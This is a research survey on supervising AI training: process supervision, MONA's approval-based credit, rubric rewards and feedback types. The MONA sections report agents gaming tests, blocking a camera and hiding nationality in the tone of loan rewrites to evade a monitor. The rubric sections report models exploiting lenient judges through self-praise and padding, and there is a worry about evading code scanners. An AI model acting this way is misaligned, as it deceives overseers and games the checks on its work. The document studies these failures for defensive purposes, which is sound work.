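Wu and colleagues preferred a different design, in which the labeller and the model would use the lower-level summaries as aids and return to the original text when needed. They didn't build it, partly because model contexts were short. Now a model can write from the full book while people use passage summaries to check the result. This would prevent many of the errors caused by missing context, though a judge relying on those summaries might still reject a correct statement about a clue the summaries left out.

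### When the results come too late

Anyone with 12 hours can check a book summary properly, but some questions can't be checked that way. In *Training ML systems to answer open-ended questions*, Andreas Stuhlmüller gives two examples, whether to have a medical procedure and what risks an AI system would pose once deployed. Developers know how to train a model when they have a clear metric or can easily give feedback, but they have neither option for these questions.

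In a 2022 essay for Ought, the research organisation that Stuhlmüller founded, he and Jungwon Byun argue for supervising how an AI system does a task instead of optimising its results. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood each part of the plan, although nobody had watched a similar telescope do it.

The main difficulty is breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, an approach known as factored cognition. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, check each study for a suitable population and a low risk of bias, and then combine the ones that pass. People can demonstrate or judge each of these steps without waiting to see whether the supplements work. A model can also learn to break tasks down, since that is a task like any other.

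Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that AI trained this way could help with long-range forecasts, policy and other work where there are no results to train on. They also expect that it would gain nothing from tampering with a measure of results, because its reward would come from people approving steps whose purpose they understand.

Tampering has become a more pressing worry since 2022, when they said that AI systems were not yet good at gaming metrics. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, describes agents that often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves. The point about missing results holds for thirty-year forecasts, but it applies less widely now that developers do much of their training on code and mathematics, where a program can check the result.

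It is also uncertain how well people judge the parts. Step labels produced better reward models in mathematics, but OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* states that it is unknown how far these results extend to other fields. A persuasive explanation can mislead someone about a single step as well as about a finished answer.

Competition from end-to-end training may be the hardest problem, and Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge it. Training a whole system end to end almost always improves its score on any single measure, but the parts then stop having separate jobs that people can understand. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced structured ones. DeepSeek-R1, which learned mainly from final answers, is a more recent example. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most systems to fall somewhere in between, and thought that would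 be acceptable if optimisation for results played only a small part.

### Rewarding a step without its consequences

Scoring each step isn't enough to remove the incentive to tamper. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for its own reward and for every reward that follows:

credit for step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

A harmless-looking step that sets up an undeserved reward later therefore still pays. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a method that removes the later terms. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give each step the credit

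credit for step t = r_t + A_t

Here A_t is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its results. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training optimizes only one step ahead, but the overseer can look further, so an agent can still learn long plans as long as the overseer understands why they are useful.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so easy tests and thorough tests both score 0.9. The program then passes all the easy tests, for a reward of 1, but only 60% of the thorough ones, for a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training adds this later reward to the overseer's score, which gives the easy tests 1.9 and the thorough tests 1.5, so it favours the easy ones. MONA counts only the overseer's score of 0.9 for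 each, so it favours neither, even though the overseer didn't notice the difference.

David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that some researchers used to use "process supervision" to mean something close to MONA. The term now usually means scoring individual steps while still optimising their sum. He added that RLHF for chatbots already resembles MONA, since it typically optimises one response at a time. The book summariser also resembled MONA, because Wu and colleagues passed no reward from one summary to another.

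Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, giving both agents exactly the same rewards in the first two.

| Task | What the ordinary agent learned | What the MONA agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | To write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them | To write programs that did better on separate, thorough tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without nationality, then decide | To hide the nationality in the rewrite | To decide without using nationality |
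| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

The programming and loan agents were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent rewrote each application and then decided from the rewrite alone, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The ordinary agent triggered almost no penalties but scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

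The agent had learned to use tone. One applicant was a teacher earning $61,468 with expenses of $61,113. The rewrite described her finances favourably when the application called her Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when it called her English. The monitor wasn't the main cause of this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it, probably because the model already tended not to mention it. More generally, rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning a less faithful record of how it decides.

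The clearest figures come from a version of the camera task with a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

MONA lowered the measured reward, but in these environments much of that reward was undeserved. On programming, the MONA agent actually performed better. On loans, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The researchers chose tasks in which the measured reward was flawed, so the results don't show how much MONA would reduce performance where the reward is right. In a fourth environment, two agents bid in auctions, but the ordinary agents never settled on a way of colluding, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

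In these experiments, a second language model judged the tests and the loan rewrites, and the researchers calculated the approval in the camera task from a known good strategy. The results support the way MONA assigns credit, but they don't show how well human overseers would give approval, because no people did so in any of the experiments.

### Where approval comes from

Approval has to be a prediction of how well a step will work, not a measurement of its outcome. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the job from each rewrite, and used the score of its decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites again, because doing so affected the frozen model's decisions.

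A developer who wants MONA's protection can't use Monte Carlo labels, a popular way to save human labour, because they also depend on how a model's continuations turn out. The developer needs a judgement from someone who hasn't seen the result, or from a model that imitates such a person. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added reward is one more thing for a model to exploit.

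Heath tested replacing the overseer in the camera task with two small classifiers. They estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between their estimates served as the approval. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. It is unclear whether longer training would make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

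The developer also has to decide how much work counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that an overseer can evaluate accurately. In Lindner's example, the overseer judges an agent's approach to a research problem after an hour of work, instead of judging its result after a day. Longer steps need fewer judgements and leave more room for unexpected good ideas, but also more room for the agent to cheat within a step.

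For now, developers can use the less demanding method of cancelling the reward for any cheating they detect, as in the Beam training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models trained this way, puts confirmed hacks below 2% of trajectories throughout training, though that figure excludes undetected hacks. Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of 2025. They worry that later agents might learn to evade a monitor they train against, for example by compressing malicious code so that a scanner misses it.

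### Steps that look fine one at a time

Checking every part doesn't guarantee that the whole is sound. A dishonest employee can split a large payment to a fake supplier into twenty invoices, each small enough for a manager to approve without question. MONA addresses a related problem by not rewarding an agent's step for results that arrive several steps later. But an agent can still find a multi-step plan like the employee's by chance, or exploit the overseer within a single step. For instance, the programming agent could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

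The overseer's foresight can also lead them to approve a bad plan. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, described a case where an agent proposes a new company structure and the overseer approves it, correctly predicting that it will make money but not realising that the money will come from something shady. Lindner agreed that this would defeat the method, but he thinks it unlikely because a person who can foresee the profit will usually see where it comes from. He was less confident about prediction markets, where some traders might see that a trick will raise the score and bet on it without the overseer learning why they did.

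*MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* discusses the worry that agents will learn to produce steps that look good to their overseers. It argues that an overseer is harder to fool about one step than about the result of several weeks' work. That seems right when the overseer can follow the step, and it is another reason to keep steps short.

Some ways of splitting a problem make it harder to check. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard ones, so that its opponent can't tell which part contains the flaw. To counter this, Google DeepMind lets the opponent estimate the probability that each claim is true. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents it from knowing. Shah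 and Farquhar say this is progress on the problem. Most of their work on helping overseers now goes into debate, and they present MONA as an alternative strategy.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes agrees that judging each step before it takes effect stops training from directly rewarding an agent for seizing power or resources. But an agent must think about the future to predict what an overseer will approve, and he expects a capable agent to develop preferences about that future along the way. It could act on them later, in a situation unlike any in training. Farquhar and colleagues likewise claim only that MONA removes an incentive to cheat, not that an agent will never cheat.

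### How much does approval hold a model back?

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

Byrnes expects a much larger loss of capability, and expects it to affect routine work as well. He imagines an AI system that is designing an aircraft and proposes asking a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but an overseer would need to know almost as much about the project as the system does to recognise that it is better than a thousand similar ones. Steps taken to find something out are especially hard to approve. He doubts that an advanced system trained this way could achieve much, though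 he accepts that current systems may lose nothing or even gain.

The best reply is that judging is easier than inventing. Lindner says he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he would never have thought of it himself. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would go on to earn from the position it leads to. An agent that always takes the step with the highest total credit then earns at least as much as the expert. It can earn more, because that step may be one the expert would not have chosen.

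The proof assumes that the overseer rates every possible step accurately, which Byrnes doubts. An agent could help by explaining each proposal, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it could also use explanations to persuade the overseer to approve a bad step.

Filan proposed an experiment to measure the loss in performance. A developer would train a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, then measure how far the program surpassed the amateur. Because Go is scored exactly, the developer could tell whether the program had really improved.

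## Can an expert's rubric do the work of a test?

An expert's rubric divides the judgement of a task into criteria that a model can check one at a time, whereas decomposition divides the task itself into parts that people can check. If rubrics work, developers can use reinforcement learning on medical advice, research reports and other work that no program can mark right or wrong. Models learn from rubrics but also learn to exploit them.

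### From criteria to a reward

During training, a language model called the judge reads the task, the attempt and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. In the formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use, criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. A fault has a negative weight and counts as "met" when the attempt contains it. The reward is

R = [ Σ w_k g_k (wanted properties) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (faults) ] / Σ |w_k|

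In the reconciliation rubric, the right balance is worth 5 points, the payment error 3, the missing bank fee 2 and the forced match minus 4. Suppose a report states the right balance and identifies the fee, but says only that it "corrected a supplier payment". It earns 5 points for the balance, 2 for the fee and 4 for avoiding the forced match, so its reward is 11/14, or 0.79. If the judge wrongly credits the payment criterion too, the reward rises to 14/14, the same as for a perfect report.

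*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) points out that one such mistake can reverse what the model learns. Suppose four attempts deserve 14, 14, 11 and 9 points. The third attempt is below the average of 12, so training discourages it. If it wrongly receives 3 extra points, it scores 14 against a new average of 12.75, and training encourages it.

Some developers instead subtract the points for faults and divide by the positive weights alone, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025). The hurried report with the unexplained $30 then earns (5 − 4)/10, or 0.1, instead of 0.36. The choice barely matters in training because it shifts and stretches the scores of all attempts at a task in the same way, and the usual training method cancels out that change when it compares the attempts.

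### How experts write criteria

The best-known set of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) describes it as 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Each criterion applies to one conversation and adds or subtracts points. For example, one adds points for giving reasons to seek care, such as the risk of a leg ulcer, and another subtracts points for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

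Rezaei and colleagues set out the rules their annotators followed. The criteria should together cover everything that matters without overlapping. Each should check only one thing, have a clear yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information needed to mark it. For example, if someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, a rubric might give 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, which a judge that knows no chemistry could check. Experts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics wrote an average of 18 criteria per problem, compared with about 10 for everyday requests.

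Graders disagree even when the criteria are clear. Mahmoud and colleagues compared marks given by several language models with those given by medical and scientific experts, on about 3,200 pairs of answer and criterion in each field. The strongest models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. That is in the range of agreement between human graders reported for HealthBench. A rubric's score depends partly on who applies it, unlike the result of a set of software tests, which is the same whoever runs them.

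### Rubrics against a single score

The simplest alternative to a rubric is to ask the judge for one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics using a reference answer. With a rubric, the judge either marked each criterion separately or read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. Giving one score based on the whole rubric worked best overall. A model trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on the judge's unaided scores, and up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test.

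They also trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians' criteria were available, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
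| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference answer scored only 0.3 points more than showing the judge that answer alone, although Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method did significantly better.

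The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. In further runs, removing labels such as "essential" and "optional" raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference, perhaps because language models are poor at predicting which mistakes to look for. But generic criteria applied to every prompt, such as "the response is concise", worked worse than criteria written for each prompt.

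*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a paper on work done at Apple, compares rubrics with reward models. A model with 72 billion parameters wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests, after reading answers of varying quality and listing the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored pairs of answers on every item. A small program helped score items that language models check badly, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained a smaller model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

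Training with checklists raised the smaller model's score from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions. When the same judge scored answers without a checklist, training lowered the result to 76.1, so the improvement came from the checklist. Training with two reward models worked nearly as well, giving scores of 82.0 and 83.5. But both lowered the model's average score on IFEval, a test that includes many formatting rules, while checklists raised it slightly. The paper's title still overstates the advantage of checklists, because one of the reward models did far better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

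Those experiments also produced an early case of reward hacking. Some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

### A judge that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and another on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics written by language models. They did this once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three still stronger models marked a sample of answers against the same rubrics. The panel did not influence training, so comparing its marks with the training judge's shows where that judge gave too much credit.

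On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on about 83% of criteria and the strong judge on about 92%. The remaining disagreements matter because reinforcement learning favours whatever the judge overrates. The researchers therefore took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If a judge newly credits the payment criterion, worth 3 points, and the bank fee criterion, worth 2, and all three panel members reject only the first, the share is 3/5, or 60%.

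| Judge used in training | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

These figures are shares of new credits, not of all credits, so they may have risen partly because real progress slowed and mistakes made up more of the new credits. HealthBench gives clearer evidence of harm. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, even though the judge's scores kept rising. With the strong judge, the model's score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The decline under the weak judge is the same overoptimisation that affects learned reward models. Larger models did not avoid it, as wrong credits grew by a similar amount in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

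The researchers had a language model sort more than 53,000 cases of wrongly given credit by cause, and found three kinds of error in fairly equal numbers. The criterion "identifies the $450 payment entered as $540" illustrates them. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the requirement, as a report would if it named the payment but not the two amounts. In 35%, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. For instance, a report might subtract $90 from the ledger's figure for payments, and the judge might give it credit for identifying the typing error. In the other 29%, the judge accepted something vaguer or merely related, such as a remark about data-entry problems.

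The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. Splitting a criterion that contains two requirements should reduce the first kind, which is one reason for the rule that each criterion check only one thing.

Fan and Yoon tested judges more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general remarks. Both judges still gave credit most of the time, GPT-4o-mini in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers deleted the general remarks instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks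 the criterion as met.

Real judges have many flaws at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known flaw at a time by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then rewarded the feature and the answer's quality together.

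Self-praise took longer to appear but did the most damage. Training on HealthBench without a planted flaw raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A developer who watches only the first few hundred steps could miss a problem like this.

### Criteria that leave things out

Even a perfect judge would reward the wrong behaviour if the rubric left out something important. Suppose the expert leaves the fault out of the reconciliation rubric, so that 10 points remain. The hurried report with the unexplained $30 earns 5 points for the right balance. An honest report that finds both errors but gets the final sum wrong also earns 5. With the fault included, the honest report earns 9/14 and the hurried one 5/14.

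Rezaei and colleagues prove a general version of this. The gap between the ideal training update and the actual one is at most the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. Leaving out a few low-weight criteria can therefore do only limited harm, but a single missing criterion can do a lot if its weight is large.

To test whether omissions matter in practice, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained medical model with the version trained under the strong judge. With the rubrics, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The same models judged both times, so bad marking can't explain the reversal.

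The panel rated answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As the model met more of the rubric, its answers tended to contain more false claims, though the share of claims that were false did not rise.

The likely reason is that these rubrics mostly reward including things. Criteria requiring a fact, a warning or a style made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, in the second. Even an expert who can list the facts a good answer needs can't list every way it could be misleading or dull.

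This comparison probably overstates the reversal, for two reasons. Three language models rated the untrained model's answers higher, and no people took part. The three models were also instructed to look closely for false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training produces.

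The effect was weaker on HealthBench. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 57% of prompts when it judged without the rubrics. The physicians' rubrics showed the same bias towards the trained model, whose answers scored higher on 68%. Those rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, which may partly explain the weaker effect. But the researchers used them only for testing, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a model trained on them.

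### Hiding, revising and attacking criteria

The most obvious remedy is a better judge, but a judge has to mark every attempt at every step, and the best judges can cost at least 20 times as much to run. Several groups have therefore tried to make rubrics harder to exploit while still using a cheap judge.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly omit about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. They omit the same criteria for all attempts at a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then no longer rewarded every time. The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a stronger judge to score answers to questions from other datasets.

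| Model and subject | Best score, all criteria | Late score, all criteria | Late score, about half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
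| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600. Hiding criteria slowed the decline in five of the six cases but never stopped it. It had little effect on the best score a model reached, so stopping training at that peak would have helped more. The largest science model peaked near step 200.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a trick can still earn reward under one while the other is hidden. If two criteria measure the same thing and each is independently hidden 50% of the time, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved scores further.

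A developer can't tell when to stop training from the training judge's scores, because they keep rising. One option is to check with a stronger judge at intervals. Mahmoud and colleagues found another that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as training progressed, and in all four runs it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

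In the same test, the panel gave the untrained medical model 75% of the available reward when it was given the rubric and 25% when it wasn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. The model could apparently already write most of what the rubrics required, and mainly needed to learn what to include.

Other methods revise the rubric during training, partly because a criterion stops distinguishing between attempts once every attempt meets it. *RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of one revision by training two copies of a model from the same point, one with the old rubric and one with the new. The copy with the new rubric was 0.12 points ahead after 5 steps and 0.79 points ahead after 20.

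Revising a rubric can also catch unwanted behaviour that nobody predicted. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training research assistants, the model began to put Python code in its answers, which the original rubric did not forbid. The revised rubrics penalised this, and it became less common. To find such changes, Rezaei and colleagues have a language model compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier one. It then writes new criteria for any important difference that the rubric misses. Adding these criteria to human-written rubrics improved results by up to 8% across several tests.

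Fan and Yoon combine rubric revision with stricter marking. Their judge scores each criterion on whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. Between stages of training, the system clarifies ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to the kinds the model keeps failing. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research, their method beat ordinary rubric training by 6 to 20 points across three models.

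The gains look smaller when compared with those from other training algorithms. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 with Fan and Yoon's method and 10.6 with ordinary rubric training, but 13.3 with a different algorithm that made no revisions. Each result comes from a single run.

A fresh copy of this model trained on the final, fully revised rubric scored only 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below what ordinary training with a fixed rubric had achieved. The revisions seem to have helped the original copy because they targeted the mistakes it was making at the time. A rubric improved in this way may therefore be little help to a developer training another model.

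*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a rubric for a geography question checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model confirms that the answer is bad, and a third repairs the rubric. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

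The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Scoring with them identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% before repair and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible weaknesses instead of writing bad answers. Repair hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the improvement came from better criteria.

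Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by small margins. The researchers did not measure how often those models exploited their rubrics, so the evidence that attacks prevent reward hacking is indirect. Which model wrote the rubric mattered more than the repairs. On one test set, unrepaired rubrics picked the better answer 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the model that wrote them, and repairs added 1 to 12 percentage points.

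### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Expert rubrics take so much skilled time to write that most of these experiments used rubrics written by language models. The few direct comparisons differ on how much this lowers scores. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, training on physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8% and training on model-written rubrics based on reference answers gave 35.9%, a difference too small to mean much. In *EvoRubric* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.8 on HealthBench after training on expert rubrics and 38.9 after training on model-written ones. With expert rubrics, the score rose to 44.6 when the system also added criteria during training.

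Both tests somewhat favour the experts' rubrics, because HealthBench grades answers with similar criteria written by physicians. Even so, rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers did as well. Model-written rubrics did worse without reference answers, at 32.0%. If a language model can turn a state-based reference answer into a process-based rubric with little loss, an expert who can write a good answer may not need to write the rubric too.

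Model-written rubrics can also repeat mistakes from the question. One science prompt in the dataset by Gunjal and colleagues asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently "emulsifiers") affect solubility. A chemist would probably have corrected the question, but the generated rubric gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do, so a model that pointed out the error could lose points.

Developers can use expert rubrics to check generated rubrics rather than as training data. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely scores from generated rubrics match those from expert rubrics on five benchmarks. Its method removes shallow criteria and adds criteria for flaws found in sample answers. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best alternative did. A developer could commission a few hundred expert rubrics for checking and generate the rest.

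Expert criteria don't guarantee steady progress in training. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run that used 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria and cost about $12 in judging. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two.

Some of this research came from companies that supply human training data to AI developers and would benefit if developers bought more expert rubrics. Rubrics as Rewards, Rubric Dropout and the studies by Rezaei, Mahmoud and their colleagues came from Scale AI, and Rubricon came from Handshake AI. However, some of Scale AI's findings run against that interest, including the strong results from generated rubrics and the evidence that rubric training can make answers worse.

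Experts are most clearly useful for writing the criteria that models write badly, especially penalties. Penalties carry more weight in the physicians' rubrics than in the generated ones, and the generated penalties that Gunjal and colleagues tested added nothing. An experienced accountant has seen people under time pressure force a reconciliation to balance, so she can write a penalty for it before a model starts doing the same. She doesn't need to spend time on the first criterion, since a program can check whether the balance is $51,200.

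## How do the kinds compare when tried on the same task?

Researchers have mostly compared closely related kinds of data, such as step labels with answer labels, or rubrics with a judge's overall score. Demonstrations and preference labels differ more, and one way to compare them is by how much each reveals about what the person wants.

### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick good ones but sometimes slips. If r(c) is how much the person values option c, the probability of choosing it is

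P(c) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′))

The sum covers every option the person could have chosen. β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for preference labels.

The kinds of feedback differ in the options a person chooses from. Someone comparing two trajectories chooses between those two, while someone giving a demonstration implicitly chooses from every trajectory they could have produced. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If the owner compares two routes to the same spot and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the destination. If the owner demonstrates the route instead, the robot also learns about the destination, because the owner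 could have stopped somewhere else.

Less obvious signals fit the formula too. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to have it stand still rather than continue what it was doing. The type of feedback someone chooses can also be informative. If an accountant stops a model halfway through a reconciliation when she could have corrected one entry, she probably thinks one correction would not be enough.

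A demonstration rules out far more alternatives than a comparison does, but only if the demonstrator can produce what they want. Suppose a robot can take 100 routes, and the owner's favourite is worth 1 while the rest are worth 0. The robot has already narrowed the favourite down to four routes, so it needs 2 more bits of information to identify it. It can ask the owner to demonstrate a route or to compare two of those four.

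| | Skilled owner (β = 10) | Unskilled owner (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of demonstrating the favourite | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| Information from one demonstration | 1.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Chance of picking the favourite if it is in the pair | Over 99.9% | 73% |
| Information from one comparison | 0.50 bits | 0.08 bits |

A skilled owner's demonstration carries four times as much information as a comparison. For an unskilled owner, a comparison carries about eight times as much as a demonstration, because nearly every demonstration follows a route that gives almost no information. In this example, demonstrations become the better source once the owner can produce the favourite about a quarter of the time.

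Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same reversal in simulations. As in the table, their simulated person had the same β for both kinds of feedback, but in practice β can differ between them. For example, someone who misunderstands a robot's controls will give poor demonstrations but can still compare two finished routes.

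This complicates the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that this order is not a safe default, because the most informative question depends on how well the person can answer it. Jeon and colleagues did find support for the practice in small simulated worlds, where demonstrations narrowed the possibilities quickly and then added little, while comparisons worked more slowly but gave a more precise result in the end. However, the simulated person never made mistakes.

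A developer also has to estimate β to interpret the feedback, and overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an option worth 1 point less than the best one. Under the person's true preferences, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β). If the developer assumes that β is 1, the limit is 37%, so the mistake does little harm. If the developer assumes that β is 10, the limit is about 0.005%, so a single mistake leads the developer to almost rule out the person's true preferences.

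Ghosal and colleagues also tested this with seven people who moved a marker around a grid. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The controls were slippery, which made demonstrating hard, but people answered the comparisons almost perfectly. Estimating β from people's feedback on the other goals improved what the system learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons. Estimating β was especially helpful when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. The test was small, but it supports the idea that developers should measure how well people give each kind of feedback before choosing one.

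### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback, using software in place of people.

| Kind of feedback | What the simulated person supplies |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | A stretch performed by an expert |
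| Correction | An expert's better version of a given stretch |
| Description | A value for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

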